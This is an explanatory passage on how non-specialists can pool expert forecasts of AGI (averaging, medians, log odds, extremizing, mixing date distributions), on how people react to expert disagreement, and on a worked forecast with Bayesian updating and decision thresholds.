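After deciding how much weight each expert deserves, an outsider still has to combine their probabilities into one. Statisticians call doing this by a stated rule "pooling". The three common rules often give AGI forecasts within a few percentage points of each other, but their results can differ widely when someone on the panel is nearly certain.

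### Three rules and one panel

Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI by some year at 50%, 20% and 5%. The simplest rule is to average the probabilities:

average = (50% + 20% + 5%) / 3 = 25%

Another is to take the median, the middle forecast, which is 20%. (If the panel has an even number of members, the median is halfway between the middle two.)

The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. Each probability p first becomes odds, p / (1 − p), which gives 1, 0.25 and 0.0526. The odds are then multiplied together, and the nth root of the product, where n is the number of experts, is the pooled odds:

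pooled odds = (1 × 0.25 × 0.0526)^(1/3) ≈ 0.236

pooled probability = 0.236 / (1 + 0.236) ≈ 19%

Some papers call this averaging the log odds, because the logarithm of the pooled odds is the average of the experts' logarithms.

The rules come apart if the third expert becomes more extreme:

| Third expert's forecast | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20% | 19% |
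| 0.1% | 23% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.0001% | 23% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 0% | 23% | 20% | 0% |

One person who says zero can bring the geometric mean of odds to zero, whatever everyone else says. The other two rules give nearly the same result whether that person says 5% or one in a million.

The choice of rule makes almost no difference in the best-known dispute about timelines. With Kokotajlo at 50% and Erdil at 20%, the average is 35% and the geometric mean of odds gives 33%. The choice matters much more for forecasts of catastrophe. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the two groups' final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Their average is about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. Anyone who quotes a pooled risk of AI catastrophe should therefore say which rule they used.

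### When should one extreme opinion count?

The right rule for combining forecasts depends on what the experts' numbers mean. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each of several rules gives exactly the right probability. Averaging is exact when each forecast applies to a different situation and nobody knows which one is real. Their example is an ambiguous question about "Cambridge". If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts, and the questioner is equally likely to mean either, the right probability is 55%.

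An AI panel can resemble this if its members disagree about one big premise. Suppose one model of AI research implies a 20% chance of AGI by a set year, another implies 0.001%, and an outsider thinks each model is equally likely to be right. The outsider's estimate should then be about 10%, however small the second number is. The geometric mean of odds would give 0.16%. The online post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers an outsider who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and can't tell whom to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

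Real experts rarely stake everything on one premise, though. Erdil's 20% presumably includes some chance that he is wrong about self-improvement.

The geometric mean of odds is also exact when two experts have separate evidence and both exaggerate it by the right amount. Suppose both start from even odds and each has evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1, but each is overconfident and reports 16 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence justify 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, which is also the geometric mean of the two reports. The rule averages the reports instead of combining the evidence behind them, and the experts' overconfidence cancels out that error.

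The weight an extreme forecast deserves depends mainly on whether the forecaster knows something the others don't. Someone who has seen the face-down card should outweigh any number of people who are guessing, and the geometric mean of odds gives her that weight. But someone who forecasts a 0.1% chance of AGI by a given year is claiming to be wrong only once in a thousand such cases, and forecasters in this field have no record that would support that claim. The superforecasters gave AI a low chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it went on to win, so low forecasts deserve caution. Unless the expert can point to a specific fact that rules AGI out, an outsider should probably read 0.1% as "very unlikely" and use the average or the median.

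The average has the opposite weakness, because people who know nothing and say 50% can pull it towards the middle. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI system that makes each forecast five times. If its forecast is about 95% but one of the five runs fails and is counted as 50%, the average drops by about nine percentage points and the log-odds version by only about four.

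The median resists both kinds of outlier, but it is unstable when a panel has split into two camps. If eleven members say 90% and ten say 10%, the median is 90%. If one of the eleven then switches to 10%, the median falls to 10%.

### Why pooling helps, and how little that can mean

Suppose half of a panel gives a 90% chance of AGI by some year and the other half gives 10%. If AGI arrives by then, the first half get a Brier score of 0.01 and the second half get 0.81. If it doesn't, the scores are reversed. Either way, the members' average score is 0.41, while a pooled forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

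This isn't a coincidence. For any set of forecasts and either outcome:

average member's score = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

In the split panel, each forecast is 0.4 away from the average, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The members' average squared error, 0.41, is the average forecast's squared error, 0.25, plus this variance. For the panel that said 50%, 20% and 5%, the variance is 0.035, so the average forecast's squared error is sure to be 0.035 lower than the members' average. This guarantee covers only the average of the probabilities. *Agentic Forecasting* prefers to average log odds on one set of questions, but it bases this on results rather than a proof. It also points out that the average forecast needn't beat every member. In the split panel, half the members beat it easily.

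Pooling guarantees an improvement, but here it only avoids the score of 0.81. Someone who had never heard of AI could also say 50% and score 0.25. The gain from pooling grows as the panel disagrees more, but only because the members' scores get worse.

The combined forecast of 50% also doesn't show whether the panel agrees, which an outsider would want to know. If every member says 50%, perhaps nobody can do better. But if half say 90% and half say 10%, and one camp is right about the chances, finding out which camp it is would improve the expected score from 0.25 to 0.09.

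### Pushing the forecast away from 50%

An average can also be too cautious. Suppose two people have each seen Aumann's coin come up heads once, so both put the chance of heads next time at two in three. The right pooled answer is two in three if they saw the same toss, but three in four if they saw different tosses, because together they have seen two heads. All three rules give two in three either way. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin like this to show why averaging suits forecasts based on heavily overlapping evidence, while forecasts based on separate evidence need to be combined in a way more like addition.

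A common remedy is "extremizing", which moves a pooled forecast further from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to some power, a:

new odds = (pooled odds)^a

For the two separate tosses, the odds should rise from 2:1 to 3:1, which means raising them to a power of about 1.6. A power of 2.5 turns a forecast of 70% into 89% and one of 30% into 11%, while 50% stays the same.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving a combined forecast closer to 0% or 100% might work with real forecasters. One reason is that errors near the ends of the scale have more room to go in one direction than the other. If the evidence supports 99%, a careless forecaster can be at most one point too high but up to 99 points too low, so the average will tend to be below 99%. This mostly doesn't affect the median. The other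 reason applies to the median too. Sensible people who know they are missing information give cautious forecasts, such as 60% when what they have seen points more strongly to yes. Each of them is right to be cautious, but if they are all missing different things, the group is missing much less than any one member, so its forecast should be more extreme.

They tried the idea on the first year of a large forecasting tournament, in which 1,973 people answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. For each question, they divided forecasters by how expert they rated themselves, and then looked for the power that gave the best Brier scores over 80 questions:

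| Forecasters | Rule | Best power | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Average | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Average | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

Consistent with this explanation, forecasts from people who thought they knew less needed more extremizing, and the median needed less than the average. Satopää et al. (2014) list several other studies in which extremizing improved averaged forecasts. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) connects extremizing to forecasters using different parts of the available information, even when they have read the same articles about an election.

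These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Baron and colleagues chose each power after seeing the answers, and they left out a question they considered misleading, where the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing does the most damage on questions like that. Moving a forecast from 70% to 89% improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 80% of the time. In later work, Baron and colleagues found groups whose forecasts were already too extreme, so the best power was below 1. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when to "anti-extremize", or pull the average back towards the middle.

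People forecasting AI also share much of their evidence, and sometimes their mistakes. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6% average about 5.5%. Extremizing that average by raising its odds to the power of 2.5 would have given less than 0.1% to an event that happened. Both groups had underestimated AI in the same way, and agreement that comes from a shared mistake doesn't justify a more extreme forecast.

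The method also assumes that everyone started at 50%. If two experts each moved from 10% to 30% on independent evidence, their combined forecast should be about 62%, but extremizing their 30% with a power of 2.5 would lower it to 11%. AI forecasters have no agreed starting point, so nobody can say with much confidence whether to push their combined forecast up or down.

### How the rules have done on resolved questions

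The three rules have mostly performed similarly when researchers have compared them on questions with known answers. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting systems, pooled forecasts from several language models. The median scored 0.197 and the geometric mean of odds scored 0.194. That difference is far too small to favor either rule, because each score had a standard error of more than 0.02.

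With human forecasters, the median generally does slightly better than the average because a few wild forecasts affect it less. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found this when pooling groups of thirty people from forecasting tournaments. Keeping only the most promising ten or twenty forecasters significantly improved the average in several cases, but it was harder to improve on the median that way.

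Weights learned from experience seem to matter more than the choice between equal-weight rules. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, took 70 AI forecasters and checked whether a pair of weaker ones could match the best one in their group. With a plain average, 6% of the 1,121 pairs did, and with the geometric mean of odds 5% did. When the researchers fitted the weights for a weighted sum on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the figure rose to 28%. Adding a third, fourth or fifth forecaster didn't consistently help. (They picked out the best forecaster with hindsight, so this is a tougher standard than anyone faces in practice.)

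Some scoring methods can't show which pooling rule is better. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two forecasts, the average and the geometric mean of odds always fall on the same side of 50%. A test that only counts how often the pooled forecast pointed the right way would therefore give both rules the same score, even if one produced 51% and the other 80%.

None of this closely resembles forecasting AGI. The questions in Peng and colleagues' study had all resolved within about two years of the first forecasts, and Baron and colleagues' questions were open for 56 days on average. Those researchers could also learn a power or a set of weights from dozens or thousands of answers, whereas nobody has a resolved AGI date to learn from. The warning about extreme forecasts probably still applies, because it comes from arithmetic rather than from the subject of the questions. For AGI by a given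 year, the average and the median are both reasonable defaults, and a large gap between them is a sign that the panel is lopsided and worth examining more closely.

### Pooling dates

Most people want a date rather than the probability for one year, and it is tempting to average the experts' medians. A better method is to mix their whole distributions. For each year, take every expert's probability that AGI will have arrived by then, and average those:

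pooled chance by year t = (expert 1's chance by t + … + expert n's chance by t) / n

Here is an invented pair of experts, one with a median of 2032 and the other with a median of 2060:

| AGI by the end of | Early expert | Late expert | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 2035 | 70% | 4% | 37% |
| 2041 | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| 2060 | 98% | 50% | 74% |
| 2070 | 99% | 65% | 82% |
| 2085 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

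The average of the two medians is 2046. Reporting only that number leaves out the early expert's view that AGI will probably come by the early 2030s and the late expert's view that it may take until the 2080s.

Averaging the ends of their ranges as well doesn't fix the problem. Suppose the early expert's 80% interval is 2028 to 2040 and the late expert's is 2042 to 2100. Averaging the end points gives an interval of 2035 to 2070, which implies a 10% chance of AGI by 2035. The mixture gives a 37% chance by that date, because the early expert puts it at 70%. The mixture's own 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2085.

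Even the mixture's median needs careful interpretation. It falls in 2041, between two clusters of probability. Nobody on the panel expects AGI around then, and each expert gives that year only about a 1% chance.

Mixing also works when some experts doubt that AGI will ever come. An expert who gives it a 40% chance of ever happening has no median date to average, but her probabilities for each year can still be averaged with everyone else's.

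The geometric mean of odds is awkward for dates because the result depends on how you divide the future into periods. Suppose one expert gives 50%, 40% and 10% to AGI before 2030, between 2030 and 2050, and after 2050 or never, while another gives 5%, 35% and 60%. If you pool only the chance of AGI before 2030, you get 18.7%. If you take the geometric mean for all three periods and rescale to add up to 100%, you get 20.3%. The rescaled version also gives the middle period 48%, more than either expert did, because it favours periods to which both experts give a substantial chance. Averaging gives 27.5% for the first period and 37.5% for the middle one however you divide the years.

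Published surveys don't all pool forecasts the same way. Grace and colleagues' 2047 date comes from a mixture of individual forecasts. LEAP's 2050 is the median expert's answer. Its range of 2039 to 2065 is closer to a typical member's uncertainty than to the whole panel's, which would also include the disagreement between members.

Averaging dates can also fail in the other direction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of quantities such as dates doesn't pool the forecasters' information. If two people started at 2060 and separate evidence moved one to 2045 and the other to 2050, someone with all the evidence might well choose a date earlier than either. But as with probabilities, this reasoning requires a shared starting point, and AI forecasters don't have one.

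### Does a lasting split call for a broad forecast?

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that most people should respond to continuing expert disagreement by having broad timelines, rather than short or long ones. His own forecast for transformative AI is an example, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

He gives two reasons against a narrow range. First, it would imply that your peers are very unlikely to have seen things more clearly than you, when by definition that happens about half the time. Many of them also come from other fields and know things that no single person is well placed to judge. Second, the experts are unsure themselves. He points to a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. He suggests that mixing the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable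 choice.

The second reason is useful because it doesn't depend on pooling. An outsider who trusted only Kokotajlo in early 2026 would still have had an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. This reason may have weakened since then, because the AI Futures group's November forecasts for 2027 suggest more concentrated distributions, although for a different milestone.

The first reason depends on the experts being peers. If one camp is plainly better informed, an equal mixture is too wide. Suppose the late expert in the table made his forecast before some decisive result came out, and would agree with the early expert if he read it. The mixture still gives a 26% chance to dates after 2060, even though the evidence has nearly ruled them out and the better-informed forecast gives them 2%. An outsider can reduce this error by weighting the experts unequally, but she seldom has grounds for very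 unequal weights.

A mixture can also be too wide because it doesn't narrow when experts agree. Imagine 100 experts who each use separate evidence to forecast 2042 with a standard deviation of ten years. Their mixture is the same as any one expert's forecast. If their errors were independent, averaging the forecasts would reduce the standard deviation to about one year. Extremizing partly corrects the excess width. A power of 2.5 changes 25% on a pooled curve to 6% and 75% to 94%, which narrows the forecast around its median. Whether to narrow a forecast like this or leave it broad therefore depends largely on how much separate evidence the experts have. For AGI, they seem to have much less than the number of experts suggests, which favours Ord.

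The opposite danger is that all the experts share a mistake, because a mixture of their forecasts gives almost no probability to dates that none of them takes seriously. Mixing Kelvin's estimates of the Earth's age with the geologists' would have produced a fairly broad range that was still far too low. AI forecasters may similarly all rely on the same few benchmarks, or all assume that no war or financial crash will disrupt the computing industry.

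One precaution is to add an imaginary member to the panel, with a very wide distribution, to represent the possibility that all the experts are wrong. If the experts' mixture gives a 1% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2100 and the extra member gives 40%, assigning the extra member a tenth of the total weight raises the pooled chance to about 5%. The right weight is a matter of judgement, because experts who share a mistake can produce the same numbers as experts who don't.

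## How can a non-specialist keep confidence in line with the evidence?

A non-specialist can pool the experts' forecasts correctly and still not believe the result. People react in fairly predictable ways when experts disagree, though psychologists have mostly studied these reactions using disputes unrelated to AI.

### Disagreement costs experts trust

In *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019) asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery. The gallery had inherited two collections of 20 works, and a different pair of experts had checked each collection for forgeries. Some pairs agreed on everything, for example that 10 works were genuine. In some pairs, both experts were unsure and said that between 8 and 12 were genuine. In others, one expert said 8 and the other said 12. Participants then chose which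 pair they would hire again.

Two experts who both say "8 to 12" leave a curator about as unsure as two experts who say "8" and "12". But participants chose the pair who gave the same range over the pair who conflicted 65% of the time, and chose experts who agreed over experts who conflicted 82% of the time. When a table showed each expert's verdict on every work, the preference for the pair who gave the same range shrank to 57%, so it may help to see where experts disagree. The choices were hypothetical and participants had no money at stake, so people might act differently with their own money.

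Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, found that people also consider sources less believable when they contradict each other than when they are vague but agree. He suggests that people take conflict as a sign that someone is untrustworthy. They may also dislike having to disagree with an expert, which they can avoid when the experts agree, even vaguely.

People's aversion to conflicting estimates seems to depend on comparing them directly with a range. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people chose between a small certain payment and a larger uncertain one. They treated the uncertain payment the same way whether they were given a 25–75% chance of winning or two sources who said 25% and 75%. But when they had to choose between those two kinds of uncertainty, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting sources.

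Someone directly comparing AI forecasts will probably be drawn to a source that appears united, such as a company whose staff all expect AGI soon, and trust a survey less because it openly shows disagreement. Or she may stop trusting both camps and decide that nobody knows anything.

Smithson and colleagues also found that people expected worse outcomes when experts were unsure or in conflict. With AI forecasts, that error may lead someone who dreads AGI to lean towards the early dates, and someone hoping for new medicines to lean towards the late ones.

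### How people explain the split

In *Why do scientists disagree?*, Dieckmann and Johnson (2019) had 605 Americans read about a real scientific dispute over sea level rise, marijuana or dark matter, then rate possible causes of it from 1 ("never a cause") to 5 ("almost always"). In a second study, they asked 373 people about salt and nanotechnology. The causes fell into three groups: differences in method or competence, personal interests and values, and the complexity of the subject.

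Average ratings for all three groups on all five topics were between 3.09 and 3.51, a little above "sometimes". People who rated one explanation highly tended to do the same for the others. In the salt dispute, people who trusted scientists less were more likely to blame interests and values. Attitudes seemed to matter more than knowledge of science, though everything the researchers measured explained only 6 to 14% of the variation in the salt ratings.

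*Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, an earlier study by the same group (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues), found that people with little education or little knowledge of a topic were the most likely to blame expert disagreement on incompetence. Those who thought they knew the topic well tended to blame bias, and the most educated tended to blame complexity and chance. Dieckmann and Johnson also cite a German study in which people suspected self-interest more often if one scientist worked in industry and the other at a university. The dispute over AI timelines is partly between industry and university researchers, so many people will probably assume it is about money.

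Deciding why the experts disagree before examining the disagreement gives a non-specialist an excuse to stop reading, whether she concludes that they are selling something, that they are incompetent or that the problem is too complex for anyone. It helps to test the explanation on particular people. For example, AI companies' financial interests can't explain why Erdil, who works for one of them, expects later dates than Kokotajlo, who doesn't.

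### Other people's estimates get too little weight

People who already have an opinion tend not to move far from it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinions. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured how much less. He asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, then showed them another student's estimate for each event and let them revise their answers. Accurate final answers earned a small bonus. He calculated the weight each student gave the advice as:

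weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, 0.5 means moving halfway towards it, and 1 means adopting it. The average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5.

In Yaniv's sample question, a student who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 learns that an adviser said 1830. Moving 27% of the way toward the adviser's date would give 1885, while moving halfway would give about 1868, close to the correct date of 1869. Averaging isn't always this accurate, but *Seeking advice* describes it as usually the most successful strategy, and underweighting other people's estimates as the most consistent finding in this research.

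Students gave advice less weight if they knew more or if their own answer was far from the adviser's. Yaniv thinks people discount advice partly because they can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's.

Suppose someone has always assumed that AGI will come around 2070, then reads a careful forecast of 2030. At Yaniv's average weight, she would move her estimate to 2059, and she would probably move it even less because the forecast is so far from her own. Ignoring a distant answer can be sensible if it is absurd, like the friend's $450 share of the restaurant bill. But serious forecasts of AGI are often decades apart, so a forecast's distance from her own guess is hardly evidence against it.

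Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, so forecasters whose dates pass without AGI will probably lose more trust than they should. *Advice taking vs. combining opinions* (2024) reports that people gave the same estimates substantially more weight when researchers called them "advice" instead of "opinions".

### Can calibration be taught?

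Training improves forecasts, at least over short periods. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. The team randomly assigned some forecasters to a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to look for reference classes, average estimates from several sources and watch for overconfidence.

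The table shows average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, so for yes-or-no questions their figures are twice the Brier scores given elsewhere.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone, untrained | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone, trained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
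| Year 2, alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Year 2, superforecasters in teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

For people working alone, the course cut the error by 6 to 10%. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that training of less than an hour improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over all four years of tournaments. That is worth an hour, but the effect is not large. By the end of a question, working in a team helped more than training. In the last week of year 2 questions, untrained people in teams scored 0.16, compared with 0.26 for untrained people on their own (lower is better).

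Training improved both calibration and overall scores, though even trained forecasters remained somewhat overconfident. Answers that forecasters rated 100% likely were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, and about 90% of the time in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute these errors to forecasters who didn't update. Most forecasters rarely returned to a question, and even those in regular teams averaged only 1.6 forecasts per question, while superforecasters averaged 7.8. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) also lists frequent updating among the predictors of accuracy, but it may not be what makes forecasters accurate, since keen forecasters probably also read more.

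It is unclear how much of this applies to AGI. The questions were open for an average of 102 days, and none for more than 418. Forecasters saw their scores and could learn from them. Time also helped more than training, since untrained forecasters in the last week easily beat trained ones in the first, but people forecasting AGI don't know how far away it is. The course probably protects people from some basic mistakes however far ahead they forecast, but these trials can't show that it makes anyone calibrated about 2040.

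### One forecast from start to finish

Suppose the outsider with a twenty-year decision to make this winter wants to know how likely AGI is by the end of 2030. She first borrows the definition that the Forecasting Research Institute used for LEAP, which is, in short, an affordable system on sale that beats very good professionals at nearly all desk work. She names the LEAP panel as the judge, and a friend as a backup in case the panel no longer exists in 2030.

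Next she needs a starting estimate, and a reference class gives her a rough one. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI for about 70 years without success. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely. After n years of failure, it gives this chance of success within the next m years:

m / (n + m + 1) = 4 / (70 + 4 + 1) ≈ 5%

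The rule ignores everything people know about AI except that nobody has built AGI yet. She doubles the figure to 10% because far more money and computing power now go into the attempt.

Writing down a number first may get in the way of learning from the experts' forecasts. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel argue in *Exploiting the wisdom of others* that people's own opinions are one of the main obstacles to using other people's opinions well, and that people might do better to suspend their own judgement. So she doesn't include her 10% with the experts' forecasts, and keeps it only to check later how far she has moved.

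She then collects a forecast from each camp. None of the three forecasters has published a probability for exactly her question, so she has to estimate one from their published forecasts. In November, the AI Futures group gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down. She guesses that the group would say about 75% by the end of 2030. She allows a one in three chance that a slowdown, a high price or a company's decision not to sell the system would prevent it from meeting her definition in time, which lowers the figure to 50%. Erdil gave about 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029. Two more years might raise that to 30%, and the same allowance lowers it to 20%. The LEAP experts' answers imply about 20% by 2039, and she guesses that a quarter of this, or 5%, falls before 2031.

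She does the same for other dates:

| AGI by the end of | AI Futures | Erdil | LEAP experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 4% | 1% | 10% |
| 2030 | 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 2039 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 2100 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 90% |

Only LEAP's figures for 2039 and 2100 follow directly from published answers to the same question. Erdil's 50% comes from his median of 2040 for a harder milestone, and the rest are her own interpretations. If she had put the AI Futures figure for 2030 at 75% instead of 50%, the average would be 33%.

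For 2030 she uses the average, 25%, since the median and the geometric mean of odds are only five or six points lower. If she had moved from her original 10% only as far as Yaniv's students did, her estimate would have been 14%. If she had consulted only the LEAP panel, she might not have raised her estimate at all, because the panel's 5% would have seemed to support her low guess. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that advice that agrees with someone's first opinion can worsen overconfidence.

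Then she checks both ends of her range. Her table gives an 80% interval from 2027 to 2100, which feels uncomfortably wide, but people usually make their ranges too narrow. Ranges they are 90% sure of typically contain the true value only 30 to 60% of the time. She tries to describe how AGI could arrive by the end of 2027 and how it could still be missing in 2100, and finds both easy. AI might already be speeding up AI research, or present methods might fail and governments might ban other methods. So she leaves the range unchanged.

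Before reading any more news, she names a result that would change her mind. She chooses a published estimate, by the end of 2027, that AI has tripled the pace of research at a second company. She thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing such an estimate if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The result would therefore be twice as likely under short timelines. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, so if the result appears:

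new odds = 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, or 40%

If it doesn't appear, the chances are 40% and 70%, and the odds become 1/3 × 40/70, or about 16%.

Her present forecast should already include both possibilities. The overall chance of seeing the result is 25% × 60% + 75% × 30% = 37.5%. The average of her two future forecasts, weighted by their chances, is then:

37.5% × 40% + 62.5% × 16% = 25%

If a non-specialist feels sure that next year's news will raise her estimate to 40%, she should say 40% now. People break this rule when they keep a low number to seem respectable while privately expecting to raise it.

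Finally, she writes down the date, the definition, her number, where it came from and the result she is waiting for, and sets a reminder to return to the forecast in three months. In 2031 she can score it. A forecast of 25% will get a Brier score of 0.06 if AGI hasn't arrived and 0.56 if it has. One score won't show whether she is calibrated, so she should also record forecasts on smaller questions, preferably dozens that will resolve within a year.

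A non-specialist should check that the tests she uses to judge forecasts will still work when she needs them. LEAP asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. METR runs that test, but it already considers its current tasks unreliable for the longest measurements, so it might be unable to confirm that AI has reached the eight-hour mark.

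### When a striking new model appears

When the LEAP survey opened on 20 April, the best result on METR's test at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, so most of the progress that experts had expected in eight months appeared in under three weeks.

It is easy to overreact to news like this. How much it should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the result would be if AGI were close than if it weren't. Companies release record-breaking models every few months, and would probably do so for years even if AGI were 30 years away. Someone might give a new record this season a 95% chance if AGI is coming by 2030, and a 90% chance if it isn't. A new record should then raise their forecast of AGI by 2030 from 25% to only about 26%. The Mythos result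 was more informative than such a record because it came so much sooner than the panel expected.

The same progress also tends to reach the public several times, first as a company's announcement, then as a benchmark score, an essay about its risks, and a rival model with similar abilities. If an outsider who gives a forecast a 25% chance treated these as four separate pieces of evidence and doubled her odds each time, she would reach 84%. If they all reflect one advance, she should double the odds only once, which brings her to 40%. She can guard against overcounting by waiting a week, listing everything the new model has changed, and then updating once.

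Underreacting to evidence is as much a mistake as overreacting. Suppose a non-specialist promised to change her confidence if a certain result appeared. If it appears and she finds reasons why it doesn't count, she should at least record those reasons next to her promise.

### When a date passes

Take two experts whom an outsider weights equally. One gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 and the other gave 5%. If it doesn't happen, the first expert had given that outcome 50% and the second had given it 95%. Bayes' rule turns those probabilities into new weights:

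early expert's weight = (0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 34%

The late expert's weight rises to about 66%. The early expert still has about half as much weight as the late one, because an event with a 50% chance often fails to happen. If the early expert had said 95%, the same miss would have cut their weight to 5%. If they had said 50% and AGI had arrived by 2030, their weight would have risen to 91%.

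Suppose that after the miss, the early expert gives 50% for 2035 and the late expert gives 10%. The pooled forecast is about 24% with the new weights, and would have been 30% if the weights had stayed equal. Newspapers will probably call the early expert discredited, and the research on advisers' reputations suggests that many readers will agree.

It also matters why a forecast missed. The AI Futures group's forecast assumes that nobody slows down, so the group can fairly point to that condition if governments halt the research. An explanation that a forecaster offers only after the date has passed deserves less credit.

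The forecast probability that something will happen by a fixed date should also fall as the date approaches without it happening. The outsider's table gives a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 and 25% by the end of 2030. If 2027 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else, her forecast for 2030 falls to about 17%, which is the remaining 15 percentage points divided by the 90 still possible. She doesn't need to adjust the experts' weights separately, because this calculation already does so.

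Sometimes she will make these changes correctly and still look foolish. Mellers and colleagues describe a question posed on 1 September 2011 about whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone before the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the rate of such deaths in past four-month periods, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. They had followed a good method and been unlucky, so she should judge her own method by its results across many questions.

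### Telling other people

If the outsider tells her family or her employer only that there is "a 25% chance of AGI", they won't know what event or date she means. She could instead say, "I think there's about a one in four chance that by the end of 2030 you'll be able to buy AI that beats very good professionals at nearly all desk work. The chance rises to about even by 2039, and I'm 80% confident it will happen between 2027 and 2100."

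She should add a separate note about how easily the number could change. The chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin is also 25%, but reading beforehand won't change it. Her 25% for AGI could become 40% or 16% by the end of next year, depending on a single report. Someone who can postpone a decision until then needs to know this, and a wider range of dates wouldn't show it.

Her forecast is an average of 50%, 20% and 5%, and an employer who knows that will be less surprised if new evidence favours one camp and moves the number a long way. She may be tempted instead to present the range as something the experts agree on, and Smithson's experiments suggest that people would find it more credible that way.

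## What should people do if the experts will not agree in time?

An employer told there is a one in four chance of AGI by the end of 2030 will probably ask what to do about it, and often the answer is the same whichever expert is right.

### When the disagreement changes the decision

Suppose a precaution costs 10 and saves 100 if advanced AI arrives by a set date, but is wasted otherwise. The units could be thousands of pounds or weeks of work. For someone who gives AI a probability p of arriving in time:

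expected gain = 100 × p − 10

The expected gain is zero when p is 10%, so the precaution is worth taking only if p is higher. An expert who puts p at 50% expects to gain 40 and one who puts it at 25% expects to gain 15, so both would take the precaution, even though the first thinks AI is twice as likely to arrive. A third expert, who puts p at 5%, expects to lose 5 and would refuse.

The threshold is the cost divided by the saving, so the same three experts can agree about one precaution and disagree about another:

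| Cost of a precaution that saves 100 | Pays above | Expert at 50% | Expert at 25% | Expert at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| 10 | 10% | Buy | Buy | Refuse |
| 40 | 40% | Buy | Refuse | Refuse |
| 60 | 60% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Even when experts fall on different sides of the threshold, the choice may matter little. If a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100, someone who puts the chance of that loss at 9% expects to lose 1 by buying it, and someone who puts it at 11% expects to gain 1.

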